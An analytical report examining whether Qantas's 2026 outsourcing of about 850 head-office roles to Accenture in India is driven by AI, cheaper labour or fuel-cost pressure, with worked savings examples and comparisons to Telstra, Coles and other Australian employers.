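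Qantas answers the complaint about lost jobs by saying it is creating others, in operations and among the 400 or more jobs at the Adelaide technology hub, which it calls its Product Innovation Centre. It also says it invests more than A$1 billion a year in technology.

The Adelaide centre doesn't replace the jobs Mascot is losing. Even if every role there went to someone affected by the Accenture deal, more than half of the 850 would still need another job. Qantas was also setting up the centre in February, long before it signed the deal, and said in August that it would open in September. Some of the positions may therefore already have been filled when Mascot staff learned that their work was moving.

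The roles probably suit only some of the affected staff. The Sydney Morning Herald described the centre's purpose as sharpening Qantas's "world-leading digital experiences" for customers, which suggests work on things like the app and the website. A marketer who runs online campaigns might fit in well, but someone in procurement probably wouldn't.

In February the union questioned whether redeployment was "genuine", meaning that the new job should have suitable work, pay, responsibility and shifts. That standard is also useful for judging November's promise. Qantas could count an accounts payable worker who becomes a flight attendant as redeployed, but the new job would fail the union's test on the kind of work and on shifts. If Qantas publishes a redeployment figure, it should also say what kinds of jobs people moved into. It could start by reporting how many of the 30 people from February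 found a suitable role, since it promised to consider redeployment for them as well.

### What the ASU has done since 10 November

The ASU arranged to meet its Qantas members on the day of the announcement. It asked the airline to explain what had changed since August, to keep as many of the jobs as possible in Australia and to give every affected worker "a real choice about their future at the airline", in Cowen's words. McFarland said the union would do all it could to save jobs.

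Early coverage of the deal doesn't mention a filing with the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In February McFarland threatened to lodge a dispute there within days unless Qantas backed away from the 30 cuts and began genuine consultation. Qantas had already ended those roles when she made the threat. The union had more time in November, because the first changes under the Accenture deal are not due until mid-2027 and Qantas had promised to consult before deciding what would happen to each person.

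The union's demands are not entirely consistent. To keep the commitment as Cowen describes it, Qantas would have to send no jobs to India and so abandon most of the deal. But the union also asks Qantas to keep "as many of these jobs as possible", which implies that some will go. This second demand is more realistic now that Qantas has committed itself to Accenture, and it leaves room to negotiate. Qantas has said that Accenture will do "some" of the work in Australia, but not how much.

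## Why move work to India before automating it?

Uri Gal's main question about the Qantas plan is why other employees must first take over the work if AI is making the jobs redundant. Gal told Jose and Chen that the decision looked like conventional outsourcing, and that it showed how AI can help a company justify restructuring before the technology has raised productivity.

Eight months earlier, Gal (2026), in *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI*, called AI consequential and expected it to have a significant long-term impact. But Gal questioned whether the cuts that individual companies attribute to AI reflect that trend, or whether companies are confusing it with decisions they would have made anyway.

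People in Sydney already pay the invoices and could carry on for a few more years until the software is ready, so the need for someone to do the work until then doesn't explain the move to India. Qantas could have invested in the technology locally during that time, and the ASU criticised it for not doing so, according to The New Daily. It is harder to explain why Qantas would train a new team in another country to do work that it expects software to take over.

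### What Accenture can offer besides cheaper staff

Accenture may be better than Qantas at making the work uniform. Teams in a large company tend to develop their own habits, so one team might approve a catering bill by email while another uses a form. Software is easier to build for one method than for several. An outsourcer brings a method it already uses for other clients and has no attachment to the local ones. Qantas's internal memo lists "simplify" and "reduce duplication" among its aims, which fits this explanation. Managers in Sydney could pick one method themselves, but companies often fail to do that because each team defends its own way of working, and an outside firm with a deadline can help. That is a good reason to hire Accenture, but it doesn't explain why the clerks should be in India.

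The need for clean data is a weaker reason to move the work first. Hudson expects connected data to help Qantas use AI faster, according to Times of Oman's *Qantas Airways to outsource 850 head-office jobs to Accenture* (2026), and she is probably right. But data engineers connect the data, and they can do that wherever the invoice clerk works. Moving the clerk's job could even make it harder. If two applications hold different bank details for the same supplier, the clerk who has paid that supplier for years is likely to know which are correct, and Qantas would lose that clerk just when it needed to find out.

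A better explanation for the outsourcing than the state of the data is that Accenture can bring tools it has already tested. It can build software for paying airline invoices, try it with several customers and spread the cost among them, whereas Qantas would have to pay for everything and make all the early mistakes itself. Qantas hinted at a reason of this kind in August, when it said it had been exploring partnerships "that have the capability to support us", according to Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports*. Qantas could buy the tools without handing over the department, but a contractor that runs the department can change the work to suit the tool and sees every invoice on which the tool fails.

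Accenture is also making an upfront investment in Qantas's data platforms, and it has experience of spending money on contracts before they bring in income. Accenture (2026) listed about US$1.14 billion of "deferred contract costs" in its accounts for the quarter to May 2026, up from US$1.03 billion nine months earlier. Companies generally use that heading for money they have spent on winning or setting up contracts and will charge against later income.

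However, Accenture would most obviously recover its investment in Qantas from the difference between what the work costs in Sydney and what it costs in India, so the funding argument depends partly on cheaper labour. It also isn't clear that Qantas needed the help, since it says it invests more than A$1 billion a year in technology.

All four answers give Qantas a reason to hire a contractor, but not much reason to hire one in India. Accenture will do some of the work in Australia, so it could presumably do more of it there for a higher price. The best argument for India, apart from wages, is that Accenture has its largest workforce there, including people who have run similar processes for other clients. Building an equally experienced team in Sydney would take time. But Accenture grew so large in India mainly because skilled staff cost less there, so wages are still behind the choice.

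Cheaper labour is a simpler explanation, and it accounts for both the choice of India and the decision to move the work before automating it. The saving starts when the work moves. Even a manager who is certain that software will replace an invoice clerk in three years saves three years of the wage difference by moving the job now. The order of events is therefore poor evidence that Qantas is insincere about AI, but much better evidence that the move, which ends the jobs in Sydney, is worthwhile for reasons other than AI.

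The Australian Financial Review's Chanticleer column talks of AI killing white-collar jobs, but it doesn't seem to disagree with Gal about what will happen. The column treats the Indian team as a stage on the way to automation, and so attributes the lost jobs ultimately to AI. Gal focuses on the move to India, the only stage with a date, and considers it ordinary outsourcing. Which description fits better depends on how long people in India keep doing the work and how much of it software ever takes over.

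### How the work moves

Corporate-services deals usually follow a similar sequence. The invoice clerk's job is again a useful example of how moving the work might help automate it.

The contractor's staff first sit with the clerk and write down each step, how long it takes, which applications the clerk opens and what goes wrong. They also count the invoices and how many don't match an order. The two companies then decide which tasks will move, which will stay and which are unnecessary. The customer nearly always keeps some of its own staff to approve large payments and check the contractor's work.

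Next, the clerk teaches the new team the job. The team watches the clerk work, often over a shared screen, then does the job while the clerk watches, and someone writes a manual. This stage is awkward because the clerk is training a replacement and has little reason to volunteer anything the new team doesn't ask about. Partly for this reason, customers sometimes offer a bonus to people who stay until the end.

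For a while the old and new teams work in parallel. They might process the same invoices and compare results, or the new team might take a tenth of the work, then half, then all of it. The customer has a reason to keep this period short because it pays for both teams, but ending it too soon increases the risk of mistakes.

After the switch, the contract controls quality through service levels, which are written targets with a penalty for missing them. An invoice contract might require the contractor to pay 98% of valid bills on time. Such targets work well for things that are easy to count. But if the contract has no target for disputed bills, the contractor can meet the 98% target while a supplier waits weeks for a reply to an email.

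By the time automation starts, the contractor has a map of the tasks, a manual and a record of every invoice that caused trouble, all of which anyone building software to do the job would want. This is probably the best reply to Gal that doesn't depend on wages, because the move forces the two companies to write down knowledge that was previously in people's heads. Qantas could have done the same mapping in Sydney and kept the clerks there, but companies seldom document their routine work thoroughly until they have to.

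The automation would normally be gradual. Software might first handle the invoices that match perfectly, then suggest how to handle the others, with a person approving each suggestion. Later it might pay small bills without approval. The team shrinks as the share of invoices needing a person falls.

The Qantas timetable leaves little time for that last stage before the move. The first changes are due in mid-2027, about seven months after the announcement. In that time the airline has to consult staff, and the two companies have to map the work, hand it over and test the new team. When the first jobs leave Sydney, people will very likely still be doing most of the work.

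### Who gains when the contractor automates

Accenture's incentive to automate depends on how Qantas pays it. Contracts can set the price per worker, per transaction or by result, and many combine these methods.

Suppose ten people in India process 200,000 invoices a year. Qantas pays Accenture A$50,000 for each person, or A$500,000 in total. Each person costs Accenture A$35,000, so Accenture makes a profit of A$150,000. Then new software lets five people do the same work. These figures are assumed, and the table leaves out the cost of the software.

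| Pricing | Qantas pays each year | Accenture's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, before automation | A$500,000 | A$150,000 |
| Per worker | A$250,000 | A$75,000 |
| Per transaction, at A$2.50 an invoice | A$500,000 | A$325,000 |
| By result, with the saving split equally | A$375,000 | A$200,000 |

If Qantas pays per worker, automation cuts its bill and halves Accenture's profit. Automating quickly would then be against Accenture's interest unless it feared losing the contract. If Qantas pays per invoice, Accenture keeps all the savings until they next agree a price. Customers know this, so they often ask for a price that falls each year, whether or not the contractor has found a way to save money.

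Pricing by result can mean paying for fewer errors, quicker payment or, as in the table, a lower total cost. This arrangement can also go wrong. If the software cost Accenture A$60,000 a year, its profit under the shared saving would fall to A$140,000, less than it earned before. Accenture would have no reason to automate, even though the two companies together would be A$115,000 a year better off. They would have to agree to share the cost of the software too.

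The industry is moving away from charging per worker, but much of the change is still to come. Genpact began as General Electric's back office in India and now runs finance, procurement and similar work for large companies. MarketBeat reported that 48% of its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 came from contracts that don't charge per worker, including those priced by fixed fee, use or outcome. The other 52% still came from charging per worker.

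Qantas has not said how it will pay Accenture. If it pays mainly per worker, the promise that AI will transform the services "in time" depends on Accenture choosing to reduce its own income. A fixed or per-transaction price would make the promise more believable, but Accenture might then keep much of the benefit of automation.

### How the order changes the credit AI gets

The order of the two steps also affects how much of the saving a company can attribute to AI. Qantas has not published its costs or expected savings, so the figures in the following example are assumptions.

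Suppose each of the 850 roles costs Qantas A$150,000 a year in Sydney, or A$127.5 million in total, but only A$50,000 a year through the outsourcer. Suppose also that software later takes over half the work.

If Qantas moves everything first, its yearly bill falls by A$85 million to A$42.5 million. Automating half the work then removes 425 roles at A$50,000 each, which saves another A$21.25 million. If Qantas instead automates first, it saves A$63.75 million by removing 425 roles at the Sydney cost. Moving the remaining 425 then saves A$100,000 each, or A$42.5 million.

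| Order | Saved by offshoring | Saved by automation | Total | Automation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring first | A$85m | A$21.25m | A$106.25m | 20% |
| Automation first | A$42.5m | A$63.75m | A$106.25m | 60% |

Both routes end with 425 people in India and the same yearly bill, but AI gets a fifth of the credit in one case and three-fifths in the other.

The difference comes from the 425 roles that software can take over. Each is A$100,000 cheaper in India, and that A$42.5 million saving counts towards offshoring if the jobs move to India first, or towards automation if software replaces them in Sydney. Automation always accounts for at least A$21.25 million, because those 425 roles would cost that much even in India. Offshoring always accounts for at least A$42.5 million, from the roles that software can't replace. Splitting the amount that depends on the order equally, which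 is the same as averaging the two orders, gives automation 40% of the total. Economists use that method to share out joint gains, but it is a convention and isn't evidence of what managers were thinking.

So a company that plans to offshore first and automate later could say that AI will eventually do half the work, a critic could say that four-fifths of the savings come from cheaper labour, and both would be right. On these figures, the company would save A$85 million a year even if the AI never worked.

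The longer the software takes to be ready, the stronger the case for moving the work first. If it takes three more years, keeping everyone in Sydney until then means forgoing savings of A$85 million a year, or A$255 million in total. Even a job that will soon be automated can be worth moving. If handing over one role costs A$60,000, the A$100,000 saved each year covers that in a little over seven months.

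Moving the work to India first also makes automation less attractive afterwards, because replacing cheaper workers saves less money. In Sydney, software that does half the work would save the employer A$63.75 million a year in wages. In India, it would save a third of that. Software that cost A$30 million a year to run would therefore pay for itself in Sydney but lose money in India. This counts against Qantas's account of the deal. A rapid fall in the price of AI would weaken the objection, as would benefits other than wage savings, such as faster payments or fewer mistakes.

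The totals overstate the savings because they leave out the costs of the handover and the software. Running both teams for three months would add about A$10.6 million. At A$60,000 a role, the handover would cost A$51 million in all, more than half of the first year's saving, and Qantas would also have to make redundancy payments. If the software cost A$10 million a year to run, automating after offshoring would add only A$11.25 million in savings, about 12% of the net total. Automating first would still account for about 56%.

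### What AI can do in finance, procurement and human resources

The example assumes that software can take over half the work. The real share depends partly on how good AI agents are, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It also depends on the task, and the departments in the first phase of the deal differ a lot.

Accounts payable is probably the easiest work to automate. Older software could already match a bill to its order when the bill arrived in a standard format. Agents can also handle a scanned letter or an email reporting that the last delivery was two pallets short. Most mistakes are easy to detect, because the order and the delivery record show what the amount should have been. But a company that lets an agent pay bills without approval needs a separate check for rare, dangerous cases, such as a fraudster writing in to change a supplier's bank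 details.

In procurement, an AI agent can compare bids, find a clause in an old contract and draft a request to suppliers. Negotiating a catering contract is harder to hand over because, even if the agent argues well, a person has to decide how much risk of unreliable service the airline will accept for a lower price, and the airline won't know for months whether that decision was right. Human resources also combines routine work, such as answering questions about leave, with work such as handling a bullying complaint, which requires a person who has the authority to act and is responsible for mistakes.

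Half is therefore a reasonable assumption for the mix of work, but it could easily be far too low or too high for some teams. Gal thinks the effect is visible in hiring, and wrote in March 2026 that firms need fewer junior employees for routine analytical and administrative work. Gal also says that experienced people who use the tools well become more productive and valuable. That suggests AI would cut junior roles in a finance department and leave a smaller group of senior staff, but it doesn't suggest that the whole department should move to another country.

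How agents perform on Qantas's own work is harder to judge. An agent that did well in a test with tidy files could still fail on the disconnected old applications at Mascot. Qantas and Accenture gave no test results or date for the automation when they announced the deal. Accenture sells AI, so it would have good reason to advertise a system that was ready to take over an airline's procurement. The lack of a date is weak evidence that Accenture doesn't have one ready for Qantas yet.

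Outsourcers' sales figures give some indication of what customers are willing to pay for. Genpact's advanced technology business, which includes data and AI, grew by 17% in 2025 to about US$1.2 billion, or 24% of its revenue. Its more traditional core business services grew by 3.7% to US$3.88 billion. Customers were buying more AI, but also slightly more of the old service. If agents had been able to take over most back-office work cheaply by the end of 2025, the core business should have been shrinking. However, these figures are about a year old, which is a long time in AI, and they measure sales rather than how well the services worked.

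### What AI is changing for India's outsourcing firms

The outsourcers sell AI, but it also threatens their existing business, which depends on people doing the work. According to Genpact's accounts, its advanced technology business brings in 24% of revenue and earns more than twice the company average per employee, so it has at most about 12% of the staff. A dollar of sales there supports fewer than half as many jobs as a dollar in the core business, so Genpact can keep growing without hiring many more people.

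Genpact's core business still depends heavily on charging per worker. About 70% of advanced technology revenue already comes from other kinds of pricing, so by a rough calculation, Genpact still bills around 59% of core revenue per worker. That income is the most exposed if software halves the size of a team. Growth in the core business slowed to 2.9% in the fourth quarter, and Genpact's finance chief, Mike Weiner, said weakness in its decision support services had partly offset growth elsewhere. Those services involve a lot of analysis, which AI can increasingly do, but Weiner attributed the weakness to a change in how Genpact sells them.

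Accenture's recent results are just as ambiguous. Its revenue rose 5.6% to US$18.7 billion in the quarter to May 2026, but new orders were weaker than analysts had expected, particularly in managed services, according to Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*. Managed services are long contracts under which Accenture runs part of a customer's business, as it will for Qantas. On its earnings call, Accenture (2026) said that a couple of large managed-services deals had moved into its next financial year for reasons specific to the companies involved. Another possible explanation is that customers are hesitating to sign for several years when AI could soon make the work much cheaper.

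The Qantas deal falls in that next financial year, which began in September. Accenture didn't name the customers that had delayed, and Qantas said in August that its own talks were still at an early stage, so there's no good reason to think it was one of them. But a contractor with disappointing orders has an incentive to offer attractive terms, such as an upfront investment, so Qantas may have had a stronger bargaining position in 2026 than a few years earlier.

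People in India have less to gain from the deal than the figure of 850 suggests. Makhana Mornings cautioned that the figure "cannot be read as an Indian hiring target", because neither company has promised to replace each Australian role with an Indian one. In the worked example, even if all 850 jobs moved to India, 425 of them would later be cut. Like the clerks at Mascot, the Indian clerks would have helped to document a job that their employer planned to do without them.

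## How far do AI, cheaper labour and pressure on profit explain the cuts?

Cheaper labour explains why Qantas chose India but not why it acted in 2026, because Indian staff have cost much less than staff in Sydney for decades. At about that time, AI was improving quickly and a conflict in the Middle East pushed the price of jet fuel to a record. The table describes roughly what to expect from Qantas if the main cause was cheaper labour, AI or the price of fuel.

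| Main cause | When Qantas would act | Which work | Where it would go | What Qantas would publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Once software worked, or nearly did | Tasks that software does best | Hardly matters | Test results, number of roles automated |
| Cheaper labour | Any year | Anything people can do on a screen from abroad | A low-wage country | As little as possible about wages |
| Pressure on profit | Soon after profit fell, with quick savings | Whatever it can cut fastest | Wherever is cheapest | A savings figure for investors |
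| What happened | Talks public five months after fuel prices rose, first changes due by mid-2027 | Finance, procurement, marketing, human resources | Mostly India | None of these figures |

Cheaper labour fits every column of the table, but the timing is little evidence for it because the saving was available in any year. The choice of functions doesn't do much to separate cheaper labour from AI, since a job that someone can do on a screen in another country is often one that software can learn. Both explanations therefore fit cuts in finance and procurement. Pressure on profit fits less well than the cost of the fuel shock to Qantas would suggest.

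### The fuel shock and the savings target

In its half-year results in February 2026, Qantas (2026) reported an underlying profit before tax of A$1.46 billion, up A$71 million, and announced a share buyback of up to A$150 million. Underlying profit excludes items that managers regard as outside the ordinary business, such as legal settlements. Fuel prices then surged in March. In a market update in April, Qantas (2026) said it had not started the buyback because of the uncertainty, and it cancelled the buyback in August.

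The annual report by Qantas (2026) compares the year to June 2026 with the year before:

| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A$23.8bn | A$25.5bn | +7.1% |
| Fuel bill | A$5.0bn | A$5.7bn | +14% |
| Underlying profit before tax | A$2.39bn | A$2.06bn | −13.8% |
| Statutory profit after tax | A$1.61bn | A$1.29bn | −19.7% |

Higher fuel costs account for the whole fall in underlying profit. In slides for investors, Qantas (2026) put the gross cost of higher fuel prices at about A$1.01 billion. Hedging, the use of financial contracts to limit the effect of price rises, saved A$400 million. Higher revenue and reduced flying recovered another A$190 million, leaving a net cost of A$420 million. Underlying profit fell by only A$330 million, so without the conflict it would probably have risen by about A$90 million.

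The pressure on profit then increased. In its results release of 27 August, Qantas (2026) forecast a fuel bill of about A$3.6 billion for the six months to December. By November the forecast was A$3.8 billion, two-thirds of what Qantas had paid for fuel in the whole of the previous year.

The fuel shock came early enough to have caused the deal, but the deal is a poor way to offset this year's fuel bill. The first changes are due by mid-2027, when Qantas's 2026-27 financial year ends, so the airline may have to pay for redundancies and the handover before it saves anything. For quicker relief, Qantas raised fares, cut domestic flights and dropped the buyback.

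The savings target is further evidence against an emergency. Each year Qantas sets a target for "transformation", which covers both lower costs and extra revenue. It achieved A$393 million in 2023-24, A$423 million in 2024-25 and A$455 million in 2025-26, and is aiming for about A$475 million in 2026-27. That increase, about A$20 million, is smaller than either of the previous two. If fuel costs had forced Qantas to find urgent savings at head office, the target should have risen more sharply.

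Qantas expects its managers to find new savings every year, which explains the cuts better than the fuel shock does. It wants transformation to cancel out inflation, including wage rises, even when profit is growing. About half of the transformation benefits in 2025-26 came from extra revenue. If that share stays the same, savings would have to provide about A$240 million in 2026-27. Qantas expects A$60 million of that to come from fuel initiatives, so managers would have to find the other A$180 million elsewhere. In the worked example of offshoring, moving 850 jobs saved an assumed A$85 million a year, nearly half of the A$180 million. The Accenture deal will come too late to help much in 2026-27, but managers will need savings in 2027-28 too.

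Their own pay gives them another reason to want those savings. Underlying profit counts for half of the scorecard that determines Hudson's annual bonus. Qantas missed the minimum profit target for 2025-26 by A$36 million. The board awarded the minimum score for profit anyway, because it thought managers had responded well to the fuel shock. Hudson's bonus still fell by 35% to A$1.3 million. Qantas also left the cost of restructuring redundancies out of underlying profit that year. If it does so again, bonuses will benefit from the Accenture deal's savings without being reduced by the redundancy payments, unless the board steps in.

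Those redundancy costs came to A$33 million, excluding the closure of the Singapore airline Jetstar Asia. The public dispute in February was over 30 head-office jobs, which would mean an average of A$1.1 million per job. The ASU claimed that Qantas had removed 400 head-office jobs, which would make the average a much more believable A$82,500 or so, although the A$33 million covers the whole group. Qantas was therefore probably cutting office jobs on a fairly large scale before it signed with Accenture.

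Qantas's workforce grew by the equivalent of 936 full-time jobs in 2025-26, more than the Accenture deal affects. The company appears to be moving money from its offices to its flying business, which it could want to do with or without AI.

Qantas was also still very profitable. It earned 32.2% on its invested capital, against a target of more than 10%, and paid A$700 million in dividends during the year. Cash was tighter because it was buying so many aircraft, and its investment exceeded its cash from operations by A$75 million even before the dividends. But it could clearly have afforded to keep 850 people in Sydney.

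The high profit weakens any claim that fuel or AI left Qantas no choice. It doesn't help much in deciding between AI and cheaper labour, since a profitable company can afford to invest in software and can also want lower wages. It does make it less likely that Qantas was using AI to hide a bad year, which is one kind of AI washing. Qantas had also openly blamed fuel for the fall in its profit.

Qantas gave no savings figure when it announced the deal in November, and its August results release didn't mention Accenture, although the talks were already public. If the deal were mainly meant to reassure investors about profit, Qantas would have good reason to tell them how much it will save, and it already gives them a figure for transformation every year. Qantas had scheduled its annual general meeting for 6 November, four days before it announced the deal, so shareholders could not question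 the board there about the final terms. The announcement may have come after the meeting only because the contract wasn't ready.

### Qantas's AI and technology programmes

Qantas was investing in AI well before fuel prices rose, which counts against the charge of AI washing. After the 2024-25 results, iTnews' *Qantas is building a group-wide AI capability* reported that the airline had given senior corporate teams a generative AI assistant, which can draft and summarise text. It also planned to introduce an AI platform within a year to manage procurement contracts and "to reduce value leakage". Value leakage usually means failing to collect everything a contract promises. A caterer might owe Qantas a discount after delivering a million meals, but nobody at the airline notices that the total has been reached.

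Procurement is among the first functions to move, so this platform is the clearest example of AI that Qantas planned for the affected teams. But software that catches missed discounts saves money on suppliers and needn't replace any staff. Qantas also planned the platform long before announcing that procurement work would go to Accenture. A year later, a slide about future transformation listed "AI Procurement optimisation" with no result or saving.

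Most of the other projects on that slide are for different parts of the airline, including customer service, ticket pricing, flight planning, catering and predicting which aircraft parts will need repair. One item, "enterprise process", might cover paying invoices, but it is too vague to tell. If AI were already the main reason to cut office jobs, Qantas would probably have had more finance and human resources projects to show investors in August.

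Qantas spends A$1 billion or more on technology each year but has not said how much of that goes on AI. The total presumably also covers ordinary licences, networks and the upkeep of old applications. Technology and digital costs rose by A$27 million in 2025-26, which Qantas attributed to licences, support services and projects, mainly for transformation.

Qantas had reorganised its technology before without citing AI. By about two years into the pandemic, the airline had left Telstra after 29 years and IBM after 30, and was leaving Fujitsu too. Its technology chief, Michael Ross, wanted to untangle old systems and make costs easier to reduce when business was bad, according to iTnews' *Qantas calls time on IBM, Fujitsu in tech modernisation*. The technology team had shrunk from more than 500 people to about 170.

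Much of that account matches Hudson's email of November 2026, including the old systems, the simplification and the new partners, but it doesn't mention AI. It is the nearest thing to evidence of what Qantas does without AI, though the airline faced an emergency in the pandemic that it did not face in 2026. Ross, however, preferred specialist suppliers with "depth over breadth", while Accenture offers a very broad range of services. AI might explain the change of approach, but so might a wish to hand several departments to one company.

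The smaller technology team may also help explain the shortage of data and AI skills that Hudson complained about, although many of the people who left may have looked after servers and networks. Even a real shortage of AI engineers wouldn't explain moving procurement or payroll work, which Qantas already employs people to do. The Adelaide hub also suggests Qantas thought it could find at least some technical staff in Australia.

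### Whether it pays to talk about AI

Uri Gal argues that investors and the public view an "AI transformation" more favourably than a plain cost cut. This claim needs to be tested separately for each group, because investors generally like cost cuts anyway.

The 6.34% rise in Qantas shares on 10 November, the day of the announcement, does not strongly support Gal, because large moves were fairly normal for Qantas in 2026. On 27 August the shares rose by 4.77% to A$9.66 after annual results that beat investors' expectations, according to The Bull's *Qantas Shares Test Key Moving Average Following FY Results* (2026). They had fallen by 13.75% in the weeks before. A fall in the oil price also helped the shares on 10 November.

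Ordinary wage savings could also explain much of the rise, even if investors had no enthusiasm for AI. The shares gained about A$0.59, which added roughly A$890 million to the company's value. If the deal saves A$85 million a year, as in the worked example, the saving after tax is about A$60 million. Investors were paying just under ten times Qantas's annual underlying earnings for its shares, so at that rate a lasting saving of A$60 million would be worth about A$580 million.

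This estimate probably overstates the deal's contribution to the rise in the share price. It leaves out the cost of the handover and assumes that the savings came as a complete surprise, when newspapers had reported the plan in August. If the deal contributed less, cheaper oil or AI could explain more of the rise. The share price doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so it is weak evidence for Gal's argument but doesn't refute it. A proper test would compare many companies that announced similar savings, some of which mentioned AI and some of which didn't.

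The public's reaction is harder to measure. Some news outlets did adopt the company's theme in their headlines. CNA's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace with AI* (2026) made the airline sound as though it was struggling to catch up. iTnews' *Qantas taps Accenture for major IT and data modernisation* didn't mention the job cuts. Other headlines focused on the cuts or the union's anger. Mentioning AI clearly didn't protect Qantas from criticism, and may have attracted more, since nobody could have accused the airline of AI washing if it hadn't mentioned AI.

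Qantas's executives have an unusually direct financial interest in the airline's reputation. In 2023 the board tied part of their long-term bonus to a reputation score from the research firm RepTrak, to show that it took the damage to the airline's name seriously. The board has dropped the measure from its next bonus plan, but two earlier plans still include it, with a weight of 20% in the later one. Announcing job cuts in a way that upset fewer people could therefore be worth money to the executives who approved the announcement. This gives them a motive for Gal's kind of AI washing, but it also gave them a reason not to send jobs overseas, which they did anyway.

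### Which kind of "because of AI" fits the evidence

The evidence doesn't suggest that AI already does the work of the 850 people. Qantas hasn't said that it does, and none of the AI projects it has described runs payroll or pays suppliers without staff.

The claim that Qantas expects AI to do much of the work later has better support. Qantas had an AI programme before the fuel shock and put an executive in charge of AI in December 2025, and Accenture is to invest in the airline's data platforms. The expectation is therefore probably sincere, but it may have had little effect on the decision. If the actual savings on wages are close to those in the worked example, the deal was worth signing even without any expected gains from AI.

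The real figures could be very different. Accenture might charge so much at first that Qantas saves almost nothing until software takes over the work. AI would then be the main cause of the cuts, and the move to India would be more like a cost of getting the software. Qantas's business case presumably shows which is closer to the truth, but the airline hasn't published it.

The claim that rivals' use of AI forced Qantas to reorganise has the least evidence. Hudson referred to "leading organisations" without naming a competitor. In the list of material risks in its August annual report, Qantas warns that some competitors have lower costs, more money or government support, but it doesn't mention their use of AI. The main commercial threat from AI on the list is that customers will use AI search tools instead of dealing with the airline directly, which moving invoice clerks to India would not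 address. The list covers only large risks, so it might omit a rival with a somewhat cheaper head office, but a gap that small would hardly force Qantas to reorganise.

Hudson told investors in August that cost pressures were set to continue and that transformation would help Qantas manage them, "including through the increased use of technology and AI". In that account AI is one way to control costs, so it doesn't compete with cost-cutting as an explanation. This is probably closer to how Qantas's managers saw the deal than the November email, which mentioned efficiency but put much more emphasis on how fast AI was changing the world.

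## What happened at other Australian employers that cited AI or hired Accenture?

Several other large Australian companies sent office work to Asia in 2026 or said they would. Newell reports in *Supermarket giant Coles follows Qantas with hundreds of jobs to move offshore* that Telstra announced such plans in February, National Australia Bank in May, Woolworths in June and Coles in August. None of these companies is an airline, so the fuel shock looks like an even weaker explanation for why Qantas acted in 2026. The companies may have been reacting to AI, to rising wages or to each other.

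Five employers are worth comparing with Qantas because they cited AI, hired Accenture or did both.

| Employer | Main reason given | Jobs | Where the work went | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telstra's venture with Accenture, February 2026 | Faster work on data and AI | 209 proposed | Partly to India | A source said the venture had underperformed, which it denied |
| Coles, August 2026 | Skills, digital services, lower costs | Several hundred | Accenture, mostly in India | The chief executive's email to staff also mentioned AI |
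| Commonwealth Bank, July 2025 | A voice bot had reduced calls | 45 | It stayed with the same staff | The bank admitted an error and kept the jobs |
| Atlassian, March 2026 | AI changed the skills and roles it needed | About 1,600 | No outsourcing deal | Little so far |
| WiseTech, February 2026 | AI changed how people write software | About 2,000 planned | No outsourcing deal | About 1,200 jobs gone by August, with figures on productivity |

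### Telstra's cuts inside and outside the Accenture venture

Telstra and Accenture announced their joint venture in January 2025, to modernise Telstra's data systems and build AI tools. Accenture owns 60% and Telstra 40%, according to Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India*. The CWU, a union, told members in *Telstra has announced a joint venture with Accenture* that the deal would affect 726 roles in Australia and India. At that stage, "affected" could mean only a change of employer, because Telstra offered its data and AI staff places in the venture.

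The venture started work in April 2025. About ten months later it proposed to cut 209 positions, ending some and moving others to its team in India. If all 209 came from the original 726, the proposal would cut 29% of them. A spokesperson said the changes would let the venture use Accenture's "advanced AI expertise and specialist hub in India" to deliver Telstra's plans more quickly, and expected "improved cost efficiencies" over time, according to iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions*.

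The people losing these jobs worked on data and AI, so the venture was moving some AI development to India. It didn't claim that AI had replaced them, though it did say it was cutting roles "where work is no longer needed". That might include some automated tasks, but it might equally mean that a project had finished.

A source told iTnews that the venture had fallen short on introducing AI-enabled services and on making new data platforms do everything the old ones did. The venture denied this and said it had made "strong progress", including shutting down old platforms. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and neither side gave figures, but the allegation is relevant because Accenture's job at Qantas also includes modernising old systems. If the source is right, the venture moved jobs to India while its technology work was behind schedule.

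On the same day, Telstra proposed larger cuts outside the venture, removing 631 roles from Telstra Enterprise, the division that serves businesses and governments. Some of the work would go to the Indian technology company Infosys, which would create 254 positions. Information Age reported that those jobs were expected to stay in Australia and be open to Telstra staff. Telstra said 442 roles would be lost after it redeployed some people, and that it had not proposed to replace any of the roles with AI.

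Some coverage mixes up the two sets of cuts. Newell wrote that hundreds of jobs would go to India as part of a plan to cut 650, which is roughly the Enterprise figure, but the announced move to India concerned the venture's 209 jobs. In August 2026 Information Age wrote that the venture's rollout had led Telstra to cut thousands of positions, but Information Age's own earlier report doesn't support that. Telstra proposed its biggest recent round of cuts, 2,800 jobs in Enterprise, in 2024, before it announced the venture.

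Telstra also could have blamed AI for job cuts but chose not to. In May 2025 its chief executive, Vicki Brady, told investors that the company would probably have a smaller workforce by 2030, partly because of AI. Two months later Telstra announced about 550 job cuts and denied that its growing use of AI had caused them. Companies evidently don't always want to blame AI, perhaps because remaining staff would wonder whether their jobs are next.

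Telstra said it wanted AI expertise from Infosys, an Indian company. It handed work to Infosys and expected the new jobs to stay in Australia. A large employer such as Qantas can therefore get a contractor's AI expertise without sending all the work abroad.

### How Coles explained a similar deal

Coles confirmed on 7 August 2026 that it would give Accenture more of its back-office work in finance, marketing, human resources and technology. Finance, marketing and human resources are also among the first functions to move at Qantas. Black reports in *Supermarket giant raked over coals for shedding jobs* that Coles spoke of "several hundreds" of roles; The Australian Financial Review put the number at up to 1,000.

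A Coles spokesperson explained the deal by citing new global competitors and the need for "global skills and resources" to give customers better digital services, and said it would also reduce costs, according to iTnews' *Coles' tech teams to be impacted as outsourcing to Accenture deepens*. Coles' public explanation did not mention AI.

In an email to staff, Coles chief executive Leah Weckert wrote that Accenture would help the company "modernise our technology and accelerate the use of AI", but she put this after access to skills and talent (Jha, 2026, *Coles to shift head office roles to India under expanded Accenture agreement*). Coles was also blunter than Qantas about money, saying that "maintaining our cost leadership is critical in this increasingly competitive environment".

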